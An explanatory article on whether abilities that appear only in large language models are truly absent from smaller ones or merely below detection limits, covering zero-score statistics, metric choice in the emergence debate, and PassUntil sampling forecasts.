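# Is an ability that appears only in large AI models absent from smaller ones, or present but too weak to detect?

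## What a score of zero can and cannot show

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In a large language model, a neural network makes the predictions using billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers tune by training the network on a huge body of text. Researchers measure a model's scale by its number of parameters, the amount of training text, or the amount of computation used in training.

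Developers track pre-training, the main stage of training, by measuring the pre-training loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. The loss falls smoothly as scale grows. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes this as a power law, meaning roughly that each doubling of scale cuts the loss by the same proportion. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The power law is still only an observed regularity, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that it may break down at scales nobody has tried.

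People want models that can do tasks, not just reach a low loss, so researchers also test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually with known answers. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Benchmark scores do not always improve as smoothly as loss does. On some tasks, every model below a certain scale scores zero or at the chance level (the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options), while larger models score much higher.

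Wei and colleagues gave the usual definition of an emergent ability, one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, did no better than chance on it when the prompt included one worked example. OpenAI suspected that the network's design or training objective was responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same broad design but 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. GPT-3's score was accurate, but PaLM's result contradicted OpenAI's explanation for it.

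The word "present" in the definition is hard to apply because Wei and colleagues plotted scores, and a low score is indirect evidence about whether a model has an ability.

Researchers also disagree about how suddenly an ability must appear to count as emergent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the ability must appear abruptly or unpredictably, or only has to appear with scale without being designed in. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers still "disagree on how unpredictable these capability leaps truly are". Sparse data is part of the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that a smooth curve can look like a jump when only five models span many orders of magnitude. Some researchers attribute the jumps to the choice of metric.

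### Four claims inside "the small model cannot do it"

Suppose a small model answers 100 questions and gets none right. Someone who concludes that the model cannot do the task might mean any of the following.

- Its success probability is zero, where success probability is the chance that this model, asked in this way, produces a correct answer to a given question.
- Its success probability is above zero but lies below the detection limit, the smallest value that a test of this size can tell from nothing.
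- The model has the ability and the test masks it, because a correct answer also requires something else that the model cannot do, such as keeping to an unfamiliar answer format.
- Nothing inside the model could produce the right answer except by luck, however anyone asked.

Each of the four would account for 100 wrong answers in a row, so the score alone cannot choose among them.

A language model's probability of giving a correct answer is almost never exactly zero. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the standard conversion from scores to probabilities leaves every token with a probability above zero, so any answer can turn up given enough samples. Some sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, which does make their probability zero, but another user can change the setting. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin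 (2024) imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws each token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce any given three-token answer about once in 125 trillion attempts. It has some chance of answering every question that has an answer, yet they conclude that very few claims about its abilities are true. A success probability above zero is therefore evidence of an ability only if it exceeds some baseline.

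A program can score far above UNIFORM's rate without having the ability being tested. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and 900 of them add up to 1,099, more than to any other total. A program that answers "1,099" to every addition question is therefore right for one pair in 900, a success probability of 0.0011, but it cannot add. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test: the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, such as one of the two numbers, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. The 1,099 program fails this test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. Anyone who wants to show that a weak ability is present needs this kind of evidence as well as a few successes.

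The claim that nothing inside the model could produce the answer is about the network, so outputs are only indirect evidence for or against it. It can be true even if the model occasionally succeeds by luck. A network can also contain a good procedure and score zero because the prompt never triggers it. Harding and Sharadin accept that the criterion for having an ability may apply to a model's internal states, such as whether the network represents the property of the input that the task depends on.

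### Present under which conditions

A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries will do badly at it in a dark room, but still has the skill. Harding and Sharadin use a case like this to separate competence, which a system carries with it, from performance, which also depends on the circumstances of the test. For a language model, these circumstances are the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the procedure for sampling tokens, and the way software splits the text into tokens. They treat these as background conditions and identify the model itself with only the mathematical function that maps a list of tokens to a list of scores.

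A model can give the right answer without attempting the task. If a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will output the right sum, but this is no evidence that it can add. Machine-learning researchers, on one reconstruction of their working assumption, hold that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. This is too generous because it would count the answer of 57 as addition. The same account therefore adds that, under some background conditions, the model must succeed reliably in the cases where its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. The test of changed inputs is used to identify those cases.

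One good prompt can establish that a model has an ability, but establishing that the model lacks it would mean ruling out every possible prompt, and nobody can try them all. A researcher can support only the narrower claim that a particular model, with particular prompts and a particular number of tries, succeeded less often than a stated rate.

Changing only the prompt can change whether a model appears to have an ability. Bengio and colleagues illustrate emergence with models that became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. Larger scale had not brought a gradual improvement. Whether those models could already add large numbers depends on which prompts the test allows.

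The number of tries also matters in practice. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useless to someone who needs one answer and cannot check it, but it may be quite useful to someone with an automatic checker who can keep sampling until an answer passes. Harding and Sharadin do not set one reliability threshold for all abilities. For harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, they allow that a single situation in which the model does it may be enough to worry about.

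Success after further training is harder to interpret. Further training changes the parameters, and under the convention Harding and Sharadin adopt, a model with different parameters is a different model, so the success is strictly evidence about the new model. That seems too strict if a handful of examples is enough to bring the ability out, since so few could hardly have taught it, but about right if the training took a million. The convention gives no threshold between these cases, so anyone who claims that an ability was there all along should report how much training it took to bring it out.

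### No successes in n tries

The statistics of the detection limit are short. Let the success probability be p and let the tries be independent. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and the chance of failing n times in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that answers each question correctly with probability p = 0.001 has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of scoring zero on a 100-question test. That score would not distinguish it from a model that never succeeds. With 3,000 questions, the chance of scoring zero drops to 5%.

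The same formula works in reverse. After n failures and no success, a researcher can rule out every value of p that would have made this result less likely than 5%. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A score of 0 out of 100 therefore rules out success probabilities above about 3%, and leaves everything below that open.

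Many current benchmarks for hard tasks are small, because expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists the sizes of several. Putting those sizes into the exact formula shows how little a score of zero on each would rule out.

| Benchmark | Questions | Highest success probability compatible with a score of zero (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | 18% |
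| LangChain (tool use) | 20 | 14% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, average per task) | 55 | 5.3% |
| MLE Bench (data-science competitions) | 75 | 3.9% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 300 | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 0.6% |

The usual error bar conceals all this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score s on n questions as

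$$\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

and adds and subtracts 1.96 of these for a 95% interval. It is a sensible rule for a score of 60% on a thousand questions. At s = 0 the formula returns zero, so the interval has no width and the report reads "0%, plus or minus nothing". More questions do not repair it, since 0 out of 10,000 gives the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues single out this collapse as a false suggestion of certainty, and they found a milder version of the fault across the whole range of scores. They simulated models of known accuracy, computed the standard interval for each simulated test, and counted how often it contained the truth. With 100 questions the nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time.

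They recommend two replacements: the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1, and a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. For 0 out of 100, their upper ends are 3.7% and 3.6%. These exceed the 3% given by the 3/n rule because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the error above its upper end. The Bayesian interval's lower end is also above zero, at about 0.025%. Its starting assumption gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so no number of failures can establish absence with this method. The 3/n rule has the same limitation, since more failures lower its bound but never bring it to zero.

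All of this assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. If a model that fails a problem in one language fails it in all ten, 2,500 failures give only as much information as 250, and the detection limit is 1.2% rather than the 0.12% for independent questions. Real models fall somewhere between these two extremes. Miller calculated standard errors for results from Anthropic's models with and without allowing for this grouping. Allowing for it made the standard error on MGSM 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

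### Scores at the chance level

On multiple-choice tests the floor is the chance level, and the floor itself is noisy. A model that picks at random among four options on 100 questions has an expected score of 25% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 100} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. Pure guessing will land anywhere from about 17% to 34% in 95 tests out of 100.

To find a small real gain over guessing, a researcher needs enough questions that the gain stands out from this noise. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real difference 80% of the time (its power). Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models, and the version for comparing one model with a fixed chance level is

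$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the gain. For a model whose true score is 26%, δ is 0.01 and n comes to about 15,000. For a true score of 30% it is about 600. Run the other way, the formula shows that a test of 100 questions reliably detects only gains of 12 points or more, so a model that would average 33% over the long run can easily pass for a guesser.

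It is worth seeing how much of this is due to the guessing. Suppose a model can really answer a fraction k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 26% corresponds to k = 1.3%, or one question in 75. Now put the same questions without the options, in a form where a lucky hit is practically impossible. One correct answer is then enough to show that the model gets some of them right, and 120 questions give an 80% chance of seeing one. The four options raise the price of the same discovery from 120 questions to about 15,000. (The comparison flatters the open form a little, since a model may be able to recognise an answer that it cannot produce.)

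Comparing a small model with a slightly larger one also takes many questions. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 questions, even though both models answer the same questions and sampling adds no noise.

### Asking again and asking something new

Asking each of 100 questions 30 times gives 3,000 tries, but whether all 3,000 can be counted in the formula for zero successes depends on where the rare successes come from.

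Two models could each have an average success probability of 0.001, one because it has a 0.1% chance on every question, and the other because it always solves one question in a thousand and never solves the rest. If each model answers 3,000 different questions once, each has a 5% chance of scoring zero. If each instead answers 100 questions 30 times, the first model still has a 5% chance of scoring zero, because every repeat is an independent attempt. The second has a 90% chance, because the 100 questions probably include none that it can solve, and repeating them doesn't change that. In this repeated test, the n in the 3/n rule is 3,000 for the first model and 100 for the second, and a researcher who sees only zeros cannot tell which applies.

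Miller sets this out as a sum of two variances. He treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, endless supply of similar questions. One part of the uncertainty comes from which questions happened to be in the draw, the other from the randomness of the model's answers to them. If the researcher asks each of n questions K times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

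where x is the model's success probability on a question and σ² the variance of a single answer to it. Repeats shrink only the part with K in it. In his worked example, where success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, two tries per question cut the variance by a third and four tries cut it by half, and no number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds. He also warns against pooling all the answers as if each were an independent question, which is exactly the mistake of writing n = 3,000 for 100 questions.

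Giving a model many tries at one problem shows whether it can ever solve that problem, while testing it on many problems shows how common solvable ones are. The American standards institute NIST similarly distinguished "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" in a February 2026 report, according to *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

Repeating a question also doesn't help detect a weak ability when the sampling is not random. Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls how much its choice of tokens varies, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. On a true-or-false question where the right answer has a probability of 45%, the model then gives the wrong answer every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this rounds each question's success probability to one or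 zero. When an ability is weak, nearly all of these probabilities round to zero.

When the answer is a single token and the model does not write out its reasoning first, he recommends reading off the probability the model gives the correct token instead of sampling answers. A success probability of 0.001 is then visible on the first question, without 3,000 tries. This removes the detection limit for each question, but not the uncertainty over which questions went into the test. Longer answers are more difficult because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model can improve a good deal on every token while that product stays too small for any ordinary test to detect.

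## Arithmetic in GPT-3 under exact and partial scoring

Arithmetic was among the first abilities researchers described as emergent. Wei and colleagues report that three-digit addition and subtraction appeared in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems in the largest model, with 175 billion. On a test that mixed such problems, smaller models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation.

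Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed much of this jump to the scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Exact match gives a five-digit answer with one wrong digit the same score as a blank answer. They also argued that the tests had too few questions to detect small models' rare correct answers. Only the second claim bears directly on whether a small model ever gets a sum right, because a new scoring rule can only show that its wrong answers are closer to correct.

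Schaeffer et al. dispute something narrower than emergence in Wei's sense, namely that abilities change sharply and unpredictably with scale. They state that they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from the power law for loss. Suppose that the loss per token, ℓ, falls with the number of parameters N as

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-\beta}$$

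where c and β are positive constants. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so the per-token success probability is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now let the answer be L tokens long. Exact match gives credit only if all L are right. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score is

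$$p(N)^L$$

Under exact scoring, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 scores 3% on five-token answers, and one with probability 0.9 scores 59%. The score is 19 times as high, although the per-token probability has less than doubled.

For partial credit, Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. Its expected value is roughly L(1 − p), which is linear in p. Over the same improvement, the expected distance falls from 2.5 tokens to 0.5.

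The table below applies these formulas to the four model sizes they tested. The constants are invented for illustration (β = 0.4, with c chosen so that the 6.7-billion-parameter model has p = 0.5).

| Parameters | Per-token success | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match | Chance of scoring 0 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.26 | 3.7 | 0.13% | 88% |
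| 6.7 billion | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 4% |
| 175 billion | 0.83 | 0.9 | 39% | practically 0% |

On an ordinary plot, the exact-match scores would look flat and then jump, while the number of wrong tokens falls at every step. On a test of 100 questions, both smaller models would most likely score zero, although one succeeds a hundred times as often as the other.

### Longer answers succeed later

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove a general version of this argument. If a model's confidence in the right answer rises towards 1 with scale, and the benchmark records only whether that confidence has reached a threshold, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the crossing, however small the steps in confidence are. In their worked example, the confidence at scale λ (in arbitrary units) is 1 − 1/λ and the threshold is 0.9.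 The score flips at λ = 10, although confidence has risen by only about 0.011 since λ = 9. The proof is elementary and shows only that a jump in a thresholded score can occur when the underlying progress is smooth. Measurement is needed to determine whether a particular jump arose that way.

Their result on answers with several parts is more useful. Suppose that an answer has k fields, that all of them must be right, and that the chance of getting any one field wrong is at most aλ^(−β), for constants a and β. A single field is then sure to reach a threshold τ by the scale

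$$\left(\frac{a}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and the whole answer by

$$\left(\frac{ka}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is larger by a factor of k^(1/β). Alpay and Alakkad word this as a scale that the model must reach first, but their proof shows only that the scale is sufficient. It is not far off in their own example: with five fields the formula gives λ = 50, and the exact crossing is at 48.

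In the power-law model of the previous section, the delay can be calculated exactly. Raising p(N) to the power L multiplies the loss by L, which has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/β). A five-token answer therefore has the score that a one-token answer would have in a model 5^(1/β) times smaller. That is 56 times smaller if β = 0.4 and 3,125 times smaller if β = 0.2. On the plots' logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. In an interview, AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda made the related point that the formula predicts a sharp rise even when the answer is one token long. A longer answer pushes that rise beyond the sizes anyone has tested, so small models that do fairly well on single digits all score zero on five digits.

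### What the arithmetic tests found

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two worked examples, and the researchers sampled answers at temperatures of 0 and 1.

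They first kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the score. On targets of four or five digits, performance showed the familiar jump under exact match but improved gradually under token edit distance. Since the outputs were identical, the scoring rule alone accounts for the difference. However, they tested only four models, which makes it hard to judge how smooth the improvement is. None had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap that includes the 13-billion-parameter model at which Wei and colleagues saw three-digit sums appear. The gradual improvement also doesn't show whether the small models ever got a sum right, because the score improves when an answer goes from four wrong digits to two, even though both answers are wrong.

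Schaeffer and colleagues then returned to exact match and generated more questions. On the larger test, all four models scored above chance on both tasks. This is the result that counts against the ability being absent from the smaller models, because models that had seemed unable to give any correct answers gave some. Their success probability was above zero but too low for the earlier tests to detect. The paper does not report how many questions were added, so readers cannot use the size of the test to work out how rare the correct answers were.

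"Above chance" also needs a baseline, and they do not give one for arithmetic. A program that always answers 10,999, the four-digit counterpart of the one that always answers 1,099, would be right once in 9,000 tries. The 350-million-parameter model in the invented table is right once in 80,000 tries, which is worse than that program and only slightly better than writing five random digits.

The last test varied the length of the target from one digit to five. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^L predicts, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This supports the formula, but it does not distinguish a model that adds weakly from one that guesses, because random digits would also produce a geometric fall, with p = 0.1. Harding and Sharadin propose a test that would distinguish them, which checks whether the output follows a change in the numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues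 did not run it. Their evidence supports the claim that small GPT-3 models produce some correct sums that ordinary tests miss, but it does not show how the models produce them.

### Jumps on other tasks

Outsiders had no access to most of the other model families with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. They reasoned that jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if they are a property of the model and the task, but mainly under a few metrics if the choice of metric produces them.

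To search for jumps they used a formula from the creators of BIG-Bench. For models in order of size, with scores y₁ to yₙ, the emergence score is

$$\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score does. The formula divides the total range by the size of a typical step. Five models that score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 get an emergence score of 4. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60, they get 60.

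At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. A high emergence score is only suggestive, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 survey, had labelled by hand. More than 92% of those cases fell under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

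Both counts need some discounting. Several of the 39 metrics are specialised measures, such as scores for gender stereotypes, on which nobody would look for a new ability. The 92% would mean more beside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use the same two metrics, because popular metrics would collect most of the jumps even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues add a statistical worry that seems to me — 

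even allowing for a slip in their multiplication — a fair one. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (they put it at around a million), and among so many, a few curves will look like jumps by accident.

An average can also hide progress, even without a threshold. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on the easy half and rises from 0% to 20% on the hard half, the overall score stays at 30%. The score starts to rise only when accuracy on the easy half stops falling, and the rise then looks sudden.

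BIG-Bench had published the outputs of one model family, Google's LaMDA, so Schaeffer and colleagues could score them again. When they applied the Brier score to tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared error between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. For example, if the probability on the correct one of two options goes from 0.30 to 0.49 to 0.51, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 0 to 1, while the squared error goes from 0.49 to 0.26 to 0.24.

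Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps by changing the metric in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. One set of networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the score jumped. Another set classified handwritten characters, and their accuracy rose gradually, but the score jumped when a sequence counted only if every character was right. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in language models.

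Alpay and Alakkad looked for the effect in nine language models from five laboratories. One group of six questions asked for two numbers each. Eight models got no question fully right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute the jump to the metric, because partial scores rose gradually among the eight. But the highest partial score among those eight was only 1 out of 6, and the ninth model scored 6 out of 6, so the partial score jumps too. Size isn't the obvious explanation either, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was among the eight that failed. Alpay and Alakkad call the test deliberately small and do not offer it as evidence for their theorems.

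### Objections to changing the metric

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is over what a score is for. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei has argued that the earlier reports were sound because in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Miranda replies in the AIhub interview that a pupil who forgets to carry a one still earns marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil cannot do mathematics. Both positions hold up, because exact match is the right score for a user deciding whether to rely on a model's sums but a poor one for finding out whether a small model has any ability to add.

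Critics of emergence have a harder time with prediction. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's first reason for caring about these abilities is that the scaling curves of smaller models do not easily predict them. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critique does not explain which metrics will jump or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. The formula could be used to forecast a large model's score by measuring p in small models, extrapolating it, and raising the result to the power L. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or very large tests for anyone who keeps exact match. But they compared the shapes of curves and did not forecast a large model's score from smaller ones.

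Partial credit can also reward something other than arithmetic ability. About 60% of four-digit additions have a five-digit total, and every such total begins with 1, so a program that starts every answer with 1 gets the first digit right most of the time. A model can also lower its edit distance without doing any addition, by learning to write a number of the right length and then stop. This is a good objection to the edit-distance slope, but it doesn't apply to the larger test, where Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit only for complete answers.

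The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say "is not true". For a single question, independence isn't required, because the probability of a whole answer is exactly the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. But the formula uses one p for every position and every question, and this approximation can be very inaccurate. With an average of 0.8 per token, the formula gives a five-token answer a 33% chance of being correct. If the model always gets four of the tokens right and never the fifth, the true score is 0%. If it gets four questions in five entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, the score is 80%. The measured results support the approximation here, since accuracy on these two tasks did fall roughly geometrically with length.

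Wei and colleagues considered the metric explanation in 2022, before the critique. They noted that exact match on long answers might hide steady improvement, so they rescored three text-generation tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit. The jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BLEU and ROUGE are sharp metrics too. BLEU, for instance, takes a geometric mean of the overlap in runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four. They don't offer a similar analysis of BLEURT. Wei and colleagues also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grade is a step function even for one-token answers.

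The most informative part of the 2022 work compares task scores with cross-entropy, the loss on the correct answer. On all six LaMDA tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, this loss fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. On the generation tasks, this partly supports the critique. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose.

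This weakens the Brier-score result too. A model that puts 90% on one of two options and is right half the time has an average squared error of 0.41, while a model that gives each option 50% has an error of 0.25. The second model scores better, even though neither can tell the right option from the wrong one. A smooth Brier curve is therefore compatible with small models having learned only to make less confident predictions.

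On the three generation tasks, one of them arithmetic, Wei and colleagues found that the loss curve bent where the score jumped. The derivation assumes that loss follows a single power law, which has no such bend. The Stanford slides *Emergent abilities 2* (2026) state this assumption explicitly and question whether many abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probability. The familiar power law describes the average loss over all kinds of text, of which arithmetic is a small part. In Zhao's model, a network learns many separate skills, the common ones first, and the average loss falls smoothly even though each rare skill appears suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind and accept that some abilities may really appear abruptly. A smooth average loss therefore cannot show whether performance on any one task improves gradually. On some multiple-choice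 exams, even continuous scores stay flat in the smaller models.

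## Code and puzzles answered up to 100,000 times

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo got some correct sums from the small GPT-3 models by asking more questions, but they did not report how rare the correct answers were. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such rates by repeating each question up to 100,000 times rather than adding new ones.

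### Sampling until an answer passes

Their method, PassUntil, samples one answer at a time and checks it before sampling the next. It stops after r correct answers. If that took K samples, the estimated success probability is

$$\mathrm{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation. They also capped K at 10,000 for a programming test and 100,000 for everything else, so that sampling would end even if no answer passed. With r = 1, a question first answered correctly on the 40,000th try scores 0.000025.

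As under exact match, an answer counts only if it is completely right. The only change is that the detection limit falls to a few in 100,000 for each question. This takes less computation than it might seem, because an easy question needs only a handful of samples.

Miller's shortcut of reading a one-token answer's probability straight from the model doesn't work for computer programs, because many different programs solve the same problem. Even a single answer can correspond to several token sequences. With GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, the string "123" can be written as one, two or three tokens.

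PassUntil fails on tests where guessing scores above zero, because lucky guesses hide any small real gain. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks on which guessing should score zero, but they found that some questions could still be answered by luck. In Emoji Movie, a model has to name a film from a row of emojis, and it passes if the title appears anywhere in its output. They removed 9 of the 50 films because their titles were too easy to produce by accident, such as the ordinary word "it". From a date-reasoning test, they removed 3 of 50 questions because the model could copy the answer from the question. Small and large models did about equally well on the removed questions, as one would expect from luck. Leaving them in would have distorted the results, because a single film that a model names by accident in 1% of tries adds 0.00024 to the average of a 41-question test,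 which is 24 times a success rate of 1 in 100,000.

The estimate r/K also runs high when r is small, because an occasional early success raises the average sharply. With r = 1, the average estimate is roughly three times the true rate when that rate is 6%, seven times when it is 1 in 1,000 (about 0.007 instead of 0.001), and eleven times when it is 1 in 100,000. Because the inflation is greatest for weak models, it would understate an improvement with size and could not create one. The very low rates are still only rough estimates.

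### A straight line through seven model sizes

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. Each series had seven sizes, from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters (which they label 0.03B to 2.4B). All the models had similar proportions and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and their training loss followed a power law.

The researchers used three tests:

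- HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI, on which a program counts as correct if it passes every automatic check
- Emoji Movie, with 41 films left after the removals
- Date Understanding, with 47 questions left

Small models succeeded in around 1 in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with model size. Earlier researchers had cited the Emoji Movie task as an example of emergence because small models scored zero on it.

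The formula they fitted to the rise comes from the same reasoning as the p^L formula for arithmetic. Suppose that the loss on token i of the correct answer is c_i N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying the token probabilities adds up the losses, so

$$\mathrm{PU}(N) = e^{-cN^{-a}}, \qquad c = \sum_i c_i$$

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line in log N:

$$\log(-\log \mathrm{PU}) = \log c - a \log N$$

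The derivation assumes that every token improves at the same speed, a, that the loss on the right answer can fall to zero, and that one way of writing the answer is much more likely than the others.

If the exponent were one third, for example, each eightfold increase in size would halve −ln PU. If the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 tries, its −ln PU is 11.5. A model eight times larger would then succeed 0.3% of the time, and one 64 times larger 5.6% of the time. On a 100-question test, the three models would most likely score 0, 0 and about 6.

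On all three tests, the measured points lay close to a straight line. Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to the six smaller models and forecast the largest model's score, once from the average score on each test and once from separate curves for each question.

| Test (training data) | Measured at 2.4B | Forecast from averages | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 0.05990 | 0.06550 (+9%) | 0.05987 (−0.05%) |
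| HumanEval (code and text) | 0.04279 | 0.05191 (+21%) | 0.04402 (+3%) |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.00346 | 0.00377 (+9%) | 0.00352 (+2%) |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.002608 | 0.002381 (−9%) | 0.003112 (+19%) |

Separate curves help because questions differ so much in difficulty. On one easy HumanEval problem, success rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On a harder one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded in 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of tries. An average over both mostly follows the easy problem, which has little room left to improve. (All these rates are whole multiples of 1/1,600, so they look like the result of 1,600 samples per problem and not of the stopping rule. In that case the three zeros rule out only rates above about 0.2%.)

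The famous forecast of 0.05987 is closer to the measured rate of 0.05990 than the precision of the measurement justifies. Even with 1,600 samples for each of 164 problems, the standard error of the measured rate could be as large as 0.0005, about 15 times the difference between the two figures. The errors of 2%, 3% and 19% in the other rows better show how well the method works. On Emoji Movie, the simpler forecast was closer.

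The forecasts also extend only a short way beyond the fitted data, since the largest model took only about two and a half times as much computation to train as the largest one in the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested longer forecasts on school mathematics with Pythia, a family of open models. The fitted constants stabilized only once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's training computation.

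Hu and colleagues had too few successes on the hardest questions to fit a curve. Instead, they forecast the largest model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation between loss and success on easier questions. An accurate forecast for such a question does not show that the small models could ever solve it. The evidence that small models have a weak ability comes from the questions they did solve. Their success rates on those questions rose along a line that continues to the larger models' ordinary scores.

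### Curves that bend away from the line

Eight further tasks, the "unnatural in-context learning" tasks from BIG-Bench, gave different results. They ask a model to continue a pattern it is unlikely to have met in training. In one, the examples turn dates such as 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, and the model has to convert a new date the same way. Hu and colleagues used 20 questions per task, four worked examples in each prompt, and the cap of 100,000 samples.

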